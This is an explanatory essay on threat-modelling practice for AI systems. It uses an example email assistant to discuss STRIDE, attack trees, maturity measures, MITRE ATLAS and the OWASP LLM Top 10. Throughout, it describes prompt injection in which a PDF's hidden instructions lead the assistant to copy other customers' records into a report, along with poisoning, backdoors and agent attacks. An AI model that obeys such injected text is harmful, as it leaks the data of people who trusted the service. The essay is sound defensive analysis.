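# Threat Modelling Maturity and Scenario War-Gaming in AI Security

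## What a threat model is and what it must cover in an AI system

A threat model is an explicit account of what a system's defenders want to protect, from whom, how an attacker could reach it and what would happen as a result. Threat modelling is the structured attempt to work this out before an attack. Software engineers took up the practice in the 1990s and still use several tools from that decade. They now have to apply it to AI systems, especially those that run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce new text. It is still unclear whether threat modelling is mature enough for such systems, and whether its immaturity is what limits their security, partly because companies make few AI security incidents public.

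*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that a small company uses to process customers' emails and write market reports for them. Language models read the messages and their PDF attachments, check for duplicates, prepare the customer's records and draft the report. The full design has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties.

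In a simplified version, a customer emails the firm. An assistant, running on a language model that the firm rents from a provider, reads the email and its attachment, looks up the customer's record, fetches some market documents from the web and writes a report. It then sends the report without anyone checking it. The permission to send matters because, as *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) points out, a model that only advises a person can give bad advice, but when the model makes the decision, a missed attack is already a security failure.

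### Asset, adversary, vulnerability, threat and risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its public glossary of security terms, defines an asset as anything of value to the people with a stake in the system, including intangible things such as data and reputation. In the example, the firm's file of customer records is an asset. The Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) uses NIST's definition of an adversary as a person, group, organisation or government that does harm or intends to. The adversary in the example is a rival firm that has signed up as a customer.

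NIST defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The assistant has one because it can open every customer's record, although it only ever needs the sender's. NIST defines a *threat* as a circumstance or event with the potential to do damage. For example, the rival might send a PDF containing hidden instructions, and the assistant might respond by copying another customer's records into the report. *Risk* measures how far this endangers the firm, and NIST describes it as typically a function of the harm and its likelihood. The simplest such function multiplies the two, so a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing $200,000 (both figures are invented) comes to $10,000 a year.

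Changing one thing at a time shows how the terms differ. Restricting the assistant to the sender's own record removes the vulnerability but not the rival. If the rival goes out of business, the vulnerability remains, and a muddled email from an honest customer could still trigger it. Official definitions are inconsistent, though. One of the definitions of "threat" that NIST lists is "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which is one ingredient of risk under the usual definition.

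### The four questions

In 2020, fifteen practitioners and researchers published the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of what threat modelling is for. It does not favour any one method and is based on four questions, which Tufts University traces to Adam Shostack's book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. The questions below are quoted from the Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* page, and the comments apply them to the email assistant.

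1. "What are we working on?" The answer is a description of the system. Course material from the University of Wisconsin–Madison tells analysts to identify its users, its active components, its data and its trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.
2. "What can go wrong?" The answer is a list of threats, such as the rival's PDF.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" The firm could narrow the assistant's access to records, have a person approve each report, or decide to live with the risk.
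4. "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, leaves out the word "enough". Either way an answer needs some measure of how good a threat model is, which is the subject of threat modelling maturity.

Most techniques in the field help answer the second question. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against looking for one perfect representation of a system, since different views reveal different problems. Of the three common tools, one is a drawing, one is a checklist, and one is a way of reasoning backwards from the attacker's goal.

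### Finding what can go wrong

The drawing is a data flow diagram. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues explain that its basic form has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the analyst's control), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. Security engineers later added trust boundaries, and analysts look hardest at the flows that cross them.

A message to the email assistant crosses a boundary when it reaches the inbox, because anybody can write to that address. The threat there is the PDF with hidden instructions. The assistant uses the rented model to read the message, so customers' details leave the firm for the provider's machines, where an intruder might read them. The market documents cross another boundary because they come from websites that the firm does not run, and someone could plant false figures on one of them.

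The boundary between the assistant and the customer file is easy to overlook because the firm owns both sides. But once the assistant has read a stranger's text, the database trusts its requests more than it should, and the assistant could request somebody else's record. The report then crosses a final boundary when it leaves the firm by email, and it may go to an address the attacker chose.

The checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for six types of threat. The analyst checks each element of the diagram for the types that apply to that kind of element, such as information disclosure for a data store.

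| Threat type | What it undermines | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The rival writes from an address that looks like a real customer's |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a market document before the assistant reads it |
| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | A customer denies having asked for a report, and the firm kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A report contains another customer's figures |
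| Denial of service | Availability | Hundreds of enormous PDFs use up the firm's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A stranger's text gains the use of the assistant's database access |

A checklist like STRIDE is good at making people consider effects they would otherwise forget, but it is weaker on causes. An analyst could put the rival's PDF under information disclosure or elevation of privilege, but would not learn from the six categories that a language model may take a passage in an attachment for an instruction. Analysts who don't already know this may well miss the threat, which is one reason researchers have produced versions of STRIDE adapted to AI.

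*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root of an attack tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. Branches are alternatives (OR) unless the attacker has to complete all of them (AND). The analyst assigns a cost to each of the lowest steps and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches, so the figure at the root is the cost of the cheapest attack.

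Suppose the rival wants another customer's records, with these illustrative costs. Bribing an employee costs $20,000. Stealing an employee's login costs $5,000, for a fake login page ($1,000) AND a way past the second security check ($4,000). Going through the assistant costs $600, for a customer account ($100) AND a PDF whose instructions the model follows ($500). The root takes the cost of the cheapest route, $600. If the firm restricts the assistant to the sender's own record, that route closes and the root's cost rises to $5,000. Spending money on employees' loyalty instead would have left it at $600. In Schneier's example of a safe, raising the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000 raises the cost of opening the safe only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to another method.

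One step in the assistant's branch is hard to label under this scheme, because a language model might obey a hidden instruction in one email out of fifty and ignore it in the rest. It would be wrong to label the step "impossible" or to give it the cost of a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.02 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 emails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Sending emails costs little, so the analyst has to ask how many the firm would let through before anyone noticed. Trees that also include the defender's moves are called attack–defence trees. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies them to a healthcare system that contains a language model.

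### What an AI system adds

All of this would apply to any software that handles email. An AI system also has parts that an ordinary program lacks, and each of them enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can put something in or take something out.

Training data are the examples the model learned from, and they shape its behaviour without anyone writing that behaviour as code. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. The prompt is the text the model receives each time it runs, and it mixes the firm's standing instructions with whatever the customer wrote. Retrieved documents are texts the system looks up and adds to the prompt, like the market pages in the example. Tool permissions determine what the model can do besides writing text, such as opening the customer file or sending mail. Ordinary programs have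 permissions too, but a programmer decides in advance when the program will use them. In an AI system, the model's output determines this while the system runs.

The company that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied uses an outside provider's models instead of developing its own. A threat model can easily miss this dependence if its diagram stops at the company's own servers. The diagram would then leave out the training data and the weights, even though a corrupted model at the provider would still generate the company's reports.

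*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts attacks partly by when they happen. Data poisoning happens during training, when an attacker inserts or alters some of the data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In a backdoor attack, which is a kind of poisoning, the model behaves normally until a pattern the attacker chose appears in its input. Researchers demonstrated poisoning against spam filters as early as 2008, and the email assistant would be vulnerable to it if the firm trained a model on its old customer mail.

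In an evasion attack, the attacker does not interfere with training but changes an input to the trained model, often too slightly for a person to notice, to get a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. The well-known cases come from computer vision, where models have classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs. A customer might similarly alter a document to get it past the assistant's duplicate check.

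Model stealing, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, means learning about a model's design or weights, usually by sending it many queries and studying the answers. A thief could also break into the server and copy the weights, but the catalogue leaves such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity. An engineer defending a whole system has to consider both methods.

Training-data inference covers attempts to use a model to learn about the data it was trained on. The attacker may want to find out whether one person's record was in the training set (membership inference) or to recover the data itself. If the firm had trained its model on customer records, a customer who could only request reports could try this.

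Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it directly or plant it in an email, a PDF or a web page that the model will read while working for somebody else. Agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* cites tests in AgentDojo, a testing environment for agents, in which injected text led agents with email and calendar tools to carry out the attacker's instructions.

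The third of the four questions is what to do about it. Much of modern cryptography has been proved secure under stated conditions. In the NIST catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that defences tend to be adopted because they seem to work in practice. Anyone building a threat model for the email assistant should therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey instructions in the PDF, and check what the database and the mail server would then allow.

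### Three uses of one phrase

"Threat model" means different things to different groups, and a good deal of confusion follows from it.

In a research paper, a threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues divide these into knowledge, capabilities and goal. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. Capabilities include control over training data, the model's parameters or the inputs. The goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it perform wrongly or extract private information. A paper on the email assistant might assume an attacker who can send PDFs, cannot see the firm's instructions and wants one customer's record. Its results would then hold for that attacker.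 Researchers make white-box assumptions, which are often unrealistic, to test a defence against the worst case.

To an engineer, a threat model is an analysis of one system and everyone who might plausibly attack it. A researcher can legitimately exclude dishonest employees to narrow a claim, but a firm that excluded them from its own threat model would leave a gap, because a bribed employee could attack the system whether or not researchers had studied that case.

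Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, also use "threat model" to mean an account of how a model's capability could lead to harm. In this sense, the attacker uses the model as a tool, and the people to protect may never have used it. This kind of threat model covers who would misuse the capability, what the model would add to what they could already do, and what else they would have to do before anyone was harmed. For the model inside the email assistant, a developer might ask whether it would help a criminal write thousands of convincing fraudulent letters. This use of the term overlaps with the engineer's because developers build in safeguards against misuse, and attackers then target those safeguards, as Vassilev and colleagues observe. Even so, a firm will learn little from a developer's misuse assessment about whether its own assistant might email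 out the customer file.

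## What it means for threat modelling to be mature

Answering the fourth question, whether the analysts did a good job, requires a standard for judging their work. Length and presentation are not enough to judge a threat model by. A forty-page document with a diagram and a named owner for every action can omit the attack that later happens, while a photograph of a whiteboard can be enough to get a firm to fix its most serious vulnerability.

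Threat modelling maturity is easier to discuss as five properties than as one. A practice can have some without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

| Property | What it means | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Different analysts who study the same system find much the same threats | Two teams work separately and someone compares their lists |
| Completeness | The list includes the threats that really exist | A comparison with a list that other people drew up by other means |
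| Accuracy | The listed threats are real, and the estimates of likelihood and harm are about right | Experts check each threat against the system, and later events bear out the estimates |
| Influence on decisions | People build, buy or configure something differently because of the analysis | A change that the organisation would not have made anyway |
| Correction by experience | Analysts revise their threat models and methods after attacks and tests | A record of what earlier threat models missed, and of what changed as a result |

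Suppose two analysts at the firm with the email assistant apply STRIDE separately every year. They use the same diagram and checklist, and their lists are almost identical. Every threat they list is real, and the firm fixes them all. But neither analyst knows that a language model may obey instructions hidden in a PDF, so neither lists that threat, and the rival steals the customer file this way. The practice was repeatable, accurate and influential, but it missed the threat that led to the theft. The analysts' agreement may even have done harm by reassuring the firm.

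### Precision and recall

Two of the five properties can be put into numbers. Precision is the share of listed threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that are listed:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of real threats on the list, FP (false positives) is the number of listed threats that are not real, and FN (false negatives) is the number of real threats the analysts missed.

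Suppose an analyst lists 10 threats to the email assistant, of which 8 are real, and the assistant actually faces 20. Precision is 8/10, or 0.8, and recall is 8/20, or 0.4. If the analyst then adds five guesses, one of which is real, recall rises to 9/20, or 0.45, but precision falls to 9/15, or 0.6. Both measures count every threat equally, so an analyst who found 19 of the 20 would have a recall of 0.95 even if the missing one was the PDF threat.

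The example works only because it stipulates that there are 20 threats. In practice, an analyst can check precision by going through the list item by item, but recall also depends on threats that nobody on the team thought of. If a team counts only the threats it knows about, FN is zero and recall is 1, even if it knows of only one threat. The number of real threats has to come from another source, such as an intrusion test, a record of past attacks or a catalogue compiled by outsiders. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, for example, compared methods for the email system against a published list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models.

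Comparing two analysts' lists gives a rough estimate of the total number of threats. If one finds 10 real threats, the other finds 12, and 6 appear on both lists, the first analyst found half of what the second found. That suggests the first finds about half of all threats, so the total is about 20. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate assumes that the analysts find threats independently, but two people who learned from the same checklist will tend to miss the same things. For the two analysts who had never heard of hidden instructions, the estimate would have been close to the number of threats they had already listed.

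### How well people do with STRIDE

It is fairest to judge the maturity of threat modelling for AI against threat modelling for ordinary software, rather than against a standard that nobody has met. Even for ordinary software, there is less evidence that the methods work than their popularity would suggest. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) reports that by the early 2010s Microsoft used STRIDE on all its products but had never published a figure for the method's effectiveness, which the study set out to measure.

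The study's participants were 57 students in the last year of a master's degree in computer science. They had three lectures of two and a half hours each and a four-hour practical session. By Shostack's account, most practitioners at Microsoft had less training than this, two hours at most. In the main part of the study, which ran over two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. They had about ten days to finish, and the project counted towards their grade.

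Two of the researchers decided which threats in STRIDE's catalogue applied to the system and then marked the reports independently. They disagreed on fewer than 4% of the threats. On average, a team listed 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.36. In a third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their average precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31, though only one researcher marked their reports.

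The individual results are more informative than the averages. One team listed 17 threats, 16 of them correct, and missed 44, for a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.27. A reviewer who checked only the threats listed in that team's report would have thought it excellent. Repeatability was also poor. Three teams chose the part of the system that serves readers and advertisers, and they found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats out of 55 to 60.

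Scandariato and colleagues judged all of the students' diagrams correct, so bad diagrams don't explain the threats they missed. The students rated the method's steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and apparently didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, perhaps because they understood the task better, but ten teams are too few to be sure.

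The recall figure of 0.36 is the share of the applicable threats in STRIDE's own catalogue that students found. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in that catalogue, so a real threat missing from it would have counted as a mistake for any team that listed it and would not have counted against the teams that missed it. The students' recall of all the real threats to the system is therefore unknown, and the measure leaves out new kinds of attack.

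The number of real threats also depends on what the analysts assume. One team assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which ruled out some denial-of-service threats. Another assumed that it shared its storage with other systems, which added some information disclosure threats. The researchers accepted both assumptions. *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024) argues more generally that assumptions do much to set the scope of security work but often get little attention.

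Later work does not show that precision is reliably high. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated a 2018 experiment that compared analysing a data flow diagram element by element with analysing it interaction by interaction. Their 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system. Average precision was 0.40 for the element-by-element method and 0.43 for the interaction-by-interaction method, compared with 0.62 and 0.58 in the original experiment. Among teams using the element-by-element method, precision ranged from 0 to 0.87.

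These numbers are not directly comparable with the 0.81. The students had far less time, and Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if the team had left out its description, so the numbers partly reflect how completely teams documented their threats. Mbaka and Tuma also did not count the threats that teams missed, so their experiment has no recall figure to compare with the 0.36.

These results all come from students. Experienced analysts may well do better, though Scandariato and colleagues cite research in which students performed about as well as professionals on some other software tasks. If an AI company's analysts missed two threats in three, they would be doing no worse than well-motivated students using a familiar method on an ordinary system.

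### Whether anyone acts on the results

A threat model with low recall can still be useful. In the third year of the STRIDE study, the four teams wrote security requirements before and after their analysis. Beforehand, none of them dealt properly with authentication, although the assignment told them to. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess passwords, secure channels for login details and sessions that expired. The teams had also spent many more hours with the system by then, so STRIDE may not account for all of the improvement.

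The best evidence from a working organisation comes from *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018). The researchers taught threat modelling to 25 of the 67 employees of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. None of the 25 had applied a threat modelling method before. They were taught Center of Gravity, a method from military strategy. The analyst identifies the asset on which everything else depends, works out what it needs to function and what could take those things away, and then writes a plan to prevent that.

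Each employee attended a one-hour class and then spent up to an hour, 37 minutes on average, applying the method to their own job. They produced 147 proposals, of which they classed 33% as new, 31% as improvements on existing defences and 36% as things the city already did well enough. Two of the organisation's leaders reviewed the plans and thought that 24 of the 25 were at least somewhat likely to deal with the threats identified, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

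After 30 days, 21 of the 25 said that they had put at least one of their proposals into effect. The researchers then looked at the city's logs and incident reports for 120 days after the study:

- The city had introduced multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, for 80 accounts. It stopped attempts to hijack five accounts with special privileges.
- It had installed 1,331 sensors on machines that it had not been monitoring. These picked up 541 intrusion attempts, and the city's security contractor rated 59 of them critical.
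- It had invited outside researchers to look for flaws in one of its web services for 24 hours. They found three that the city did not know about, and the city fixed them.

This is much stronger evidence of influence than participants' satisfaction, because Stevens and colleagues could trace each defence back to a plan that an employee had written. However, they could not compare the 25 participants with similar staff who had no training. The participants might have proposed the same defences after an hour with a list of standard precautions, since most such lists include multi-factor login. The claim that all 541 attempts could have done damage rests on the judgement of the city's lead engineer for the sensors.

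The researchers consider the ordinariness of the proposals a finding in itself. The organisation complied with the applicable federal, state and local standards, but those accounts still had no multi-factor login. This is a real counterpart to the email firm's annual STRIDE analysis, because people followed a documented process that left a gap a member of staff could identify in under an hour.

Stevens and colleagues had no independent list of threats either, so the study could not measure recall. However, one employee proposed bringing in the outside researchers because automated tools miss complicated flaws, and the flaws those researchers found could serve as a partial list for checking everyone's threat models.

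### Learning from what went wrong

Correction by experience is probably the weakest of the five properties in ordinary software. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations in 2022 and 2023. Everyone agreed that analysts should revisit threat models regularly, but in practice they mostly made a threat model once and rarely updated it. The organisations usually left follow-up on the results to the development team, which often had more pressing work.

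Two interviewees said that incident responders would be especially useful in threat modelling sessions because they know which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, but responders rarely had time to attend. Teams also had little evidence for their risk estimates, and one interviewee thought they would still be guessing even with a proper framework.

The organisations also could not say whether threat modelling made them more secure. One interviewee called it "an article of faith" and described colleagues as members of "the threat modeling church". Participants did report some successes, such as a threat model made while buying a system, which they credited with later preventing a ransomware attack. But most of the interviewees were advocates of threat modelling, at organisations that the Dutch government's cyber security centre had suggested, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The sample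 included no organisations that had tried threat modelling and given it up.

Threat modelling for ordinary software sets a modest baseline for AI. Trained people following a standard method have missed most of the threats in its catalogue, and large organisations with security teams seldom check what they missed. That leaves two separate questions, whether threat modelling for AI systems is even worse and whether improving it would make those systems safer from attack.

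### Grading an organisation's practice

Organisations that want a formal grade can use a maturity model, a scale of levels with criteria for each. A prominent one is the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. SAMM covers 15 security practices with three levels each, and every organisation chooses its own target level for each practice.

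One of the 15 is threat assessment, which OWASP's *Threat Assessment* divides into two strands. The first covers the risk that each application poses. At level 1, an organisation makes a basic estimate of how likely an attack is and what it would do. At level 2 it keeps these estimates in one central inventory, and at level 3 it reviews them regularly. The second strand is threat modelling. At level 1, the organisation does this on a best-effort basis, using brainstorming, existing diagrams and simple checklists. At level 2 it standardises its training, processes and tools.

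For level 3, OWASP asks whether the organisation regularly reviews and updates its threat modelling method. The criteria include learning from past feedback, checking existing threat models for new threats about once a year, and automating part of the work. The possible answers, from lowest to highest, are "No", ad hoc reviews, regular reviews, and a review at least once a year.

One objection to these levels is that they grade what an organisation does, not what it finds. The answers for level 3 record how often reviews take place, but an organisation can hold a review every year without finding anything. The email firm could reach the top level with its annual STRIDE analysis and still not know that the PDF was dangerous. This was more explicit in an earlier version of OWASP's *SAMM*, which listed as a "success metric" that more than half of a project's stakeholders had been briefed on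 its threat models within the past year. They could receive that briefing whether or not the threat models were any good.

Grading may also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Interviewees in the Dutch study were reluctant to make threat modelling compulsory because they expected teams to treat it as a formality, and one worried that developers would stop writing things down.

Grading the process still has some value, because an organisation can easily check whether its analysts have been trained but can't count the threats they have missed. It also can't learn much from past feedback, which SAMM includes at level 3, if every team works differently and nobody keeps the results. Repeatability doesn't make up for missed threats, but without it an organisation would struggle to tell whether it was missing fewer.

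Any organisation that already pays for penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, can use them to get a modest measure of how well its threat modelling works. One interviewee in Verreydt and colleagues' study suggested checking whether a test finds problems that the threat model missed. If the testers find ten flaws and the threat model had listed four, its recall against that list is 0.4. The testers would have to work without seeing the threat model first, but several of the Dutch organisations used their threat models to plan the tests.

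## How threats to AI systems are modelled and what the methods miss

STRIDE won't reveal a kind of attack that the analyst has never heard of, so researchers have added AI components to the diagram and the checklist, and security organisations have compiled catalogues of attacks on AI for analysts to consult. Some newer software includes both.

### Extending STRIDE to AI

Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published STRIDE-AI in 2021. As Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe it, the method adds the valuable parts of a machine-learning project to the data flow diagram at three stages: collecting the data, training the model and deploying it. Analysts ask how each of these assets could fail and which security property the failure would violate, and that property corresponds to a STRIDE category. If the email firm trained a model on its old customer mail, for instance, the mail archive would be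 an asset, and it could fail by containing messages a rival had written to skew the model. That would violate the archive's integrity, so the analysts would record a tampering threat.

Starting from failures helps people who know their own system better than they know its attackers. But the firm in the example rents its model, so the first two stages take place at the provider, where the firm's analysts can't inspect the assets.

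ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that Jan von der Assen and colleagues presented in 2024, suits such a firm better. Its diagrams show prompts and pre-trained models as assets. The tool uses risk scenarios from outside catalogues of AI attacks to build attack graphs, which show how one step of an attack leads to the next. Analysts no longer have to think of prompt injection themselves, because the catalogues contain it. They still have to draw the diagram correctly, and the tool can't suggest an attack that its catalogues lack.

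### Catalogues of attacks

One of those catalogues is ATLAS, from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. MITRE designed it to complement ATT&CK, its larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both sort attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given point) and technique (how the attacker does it). The rival who wants the email firm's customer records might start with reconnaissance by reading the firm's website, which ATLAS lists as "Search Victim-Owned Websites". The PDF carries an indirect prompt injection, because the instructions reach the model inside a document. Getting the records out in a report is exfiltration. An analyst can go through the tactics in this order and ask at each one whether the firm would notice the attack.

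Most ATLAS tactics will be familiar to anyone who has used ATT&CK. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security staff, identifies two that exist only in ATLAS. One covers the attacker's access to the model, which can range from sending it queries to having a copy of its weights. The other covers preparation specific to attacks on AI, such as training a substitute model to rehearse on.

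ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques for the September 2025 version, while the version released in late May 2026 has 101, along with 16 tactics (MITRE, 2026). At least 35 of the techniques are new. The top level of OWASP's maturity model calls for a check for new threats about once a year. If a firm did its check in the autumn of 2025, its list would by the following summer have lacked at least a third of the techniques in the newer version. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. They credit 16 outside organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, with the project behind much of the growth.

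Many of the additions concern agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, reviews the relevant ATLAS entries, which include tampering with an agent's tools, planting text in its memory to affect later tasks, and using "clickbait" to lure agents browsing the web. Most of these entries describe where the malicious text enters or what it is for. Only three named techniques and a list of strategies for jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) cover how an attacker constructs the text. That is reasonable for threat modelling, where analysts mainly need to know how an attacker can get in, but less useful for testing a filter that is supposed to recognise malicious text.

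A technique's name doesn't show whether criminals use it or whether it has only worked in a laboratory. Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, and the higher grades are "demonstrated" and "realized". *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents up to July 2026, likewise separates attacks seen in real use from sandbox demonstrations and theoretical proposals. It also warns that relevant attacks may go under many names, including prompt injection, tool poisoning, malicious skills and supply-chain compromise. Two catalogues can therefore look more different than they are.

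Claims that ATLAS has large gaps call for caution, because some of the gaps may be differences in naming. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, used a system of language-model agents to extract details of 93 threats, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They report several threats that ATLAS did not cover, including the theft of commercial language models through their query interfaces. Yet ATLAS has a technique called "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", which seems to cover such thefts.

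A more serious weakness is that ATLAS is based on few cases. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, puts the number of its case studies at 57. For ATT&CK, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 182 groups of attackers and 61 campaigns. These counts use different units, so they can't be compared directly, but someone defending an ordinary network can look up the groups most likely to attack it and study their habits. Analysts of AI systems have much less of this information. MITRE has begun to fill the gap by analysing incidents as they happen. In February 2026, for example, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques and looked for the ones that attackers could not easily do without. A defence against such a technique would block several attacks at once.

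OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is shorter and simpler. It ranks ten broad risks, and a small firm could read it in an afternoon. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August 2026 and has a separate Top 10 for applications that use agents. In September, OWASP (2026) announced a control standard for agents. The security vendor Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP analysed incidents for the first time, 7,714 in all, but still based the ranking mainly on a community vote. The results of the vote and the incident analysis differed in places.

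A ranking of this kind shows what specialists worry about across the industry, but each firm still has to work out which risks apply to its own system. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) finds that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to box-ticking. It suggests ATLAS as an aid to threat modelling, but rates it only as something to assess.

### Three methods applied to one email system

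Few people have tested whether any of this helps analysts find more threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did, using the real email system that the simplified assistant is modelled on.

They began with a literature search in June 2025, which returned 337 papers. Titles and abstracts reduced these to 137, and a reading of the full texts left 8 that described a suitable method. Only four of the eight were designed for generative AI, and only one of the eight had been through a usability study. The researchers wanted methods for generative AI that someone had already tried in a case study. Too few qualified, so they relaxed the second condition and ended up with three:

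- The AI-as-a-Service framework, by Utku Gülen and colleagues, sorts assets into data, model, environment and process, and gives a list of STRIDE threats and countermeasures for each.
- ADMIn, by Vimal Kumar and colleagues, starts from known attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI was the only one of the three with its own software.

STRIDE-AI was among the eight, but the researchers did not apply it because it is designed for conventional machine learning. Its performance on a system like this one remains untested.

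The researchers applied each method to the four processes that involve AI and to the data flowing in and out of them. They then compared the threats with OWASP's 2025 Top 10, since the 2026 edition had not yet appeared. The last column below gives each risk's place in the 2026 list, as reported by SC Media, a security news site.

| Risk, in the order of the 2025 list | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | Place in 2026 |
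|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found | 1 |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found | 2 |
| 3. Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed | 4 |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found | 5 |
| 5. Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed | 10 |
| 6. Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed | 3 |
| 7. System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed | 8, apparently renamed "hidden context exposure" |
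| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 9 |
| 9. Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed | 7 |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found | 6 |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine applicable risks, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. That framework is the closest of the three to plain STRIDE, and it had no category for prompt injection, the risk at the top of both lists. It led the researchers to several older attacks on machine learning, such as evasion and model extraction. They could also fit data poisoning, which the framework does not name, into its tampering category.

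Using all three methods together would have found no more risks than using ADMIn alone. ADMIn found four of the nine risks on OWASP's list that apply, and all three methods missed the other five. ThreatFinderAI found the same four as ADMIn, so an estimate from the overlap between their lists would put the total at four instead of nine.

The most worrying omission is excessive agency, which means that a system has more access or more freedom to act than its task requires. In the simplified assistant, this vulnerability makes the theft possible. All three methods would lead an analyst to ask whether an outsider could interfere with the assistant or extract data from it, but none led the researchers to ask whether it needed all its permissions.

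These methods probably miss excessive agency because analysts check each process and flow separately against a list of attacks. A data flow diagram shows that the assistant can read the customer file, but not how much of the file it needs. Analysts can only find excessive agency by comparing the assistant's permission with its task.

Supply-chain vulnerabilities are hard to see because most of the supply chain is missing from the diagram. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that none of the methods had symbols or threat lists for things like third-party machine-learning libraries. They suggest extracting this information automatically from a program's source code and dependency lists.

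The other omissions concern what happens to the model's output. Improper output handling would occur if the firm's database ran an unchecked command written by the model. Misinformation covers false statements that people rely on, like a wrong figure in a market report. System prompt leakage occurs when an outsider sees the model's standing instructions. The first two depend on what another program or a person does next, so an analyst who looks for attacks on the model itself tends to miss them.

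### How far one case can be trusted

The study covered one system at one company, and a different method might have worked best on another system. For example, one of ADMIn's three parts covers attacks on models, and that part was of little use to a company that rents its models. ADMIn might work better at a company that trains its own.

The OWASP list is also an imperfect standard. It names kinds of risk that applications like this one often face, but the researchers did not attack the system to find out which of them an intruder could exploit. "Four out of nine" therefore measures coverage of risk categories, which is weaker than recall against a list of proven vulnerabilities. A method gets the same credit for finding one prompt injection threat as for finding ten. The study doesn't measure precision either, so false alarms would not lower a method's score.

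The researchers used their judgement to match each method's threats to OWASP's categories, and left a threat unmatched when the fit was unclear. More lenient matching might have filled a few of the gaps. The researchers also applied the methods themselves. Because they specialise in software security, the company's developers might have found fewer threats with the same instructions.

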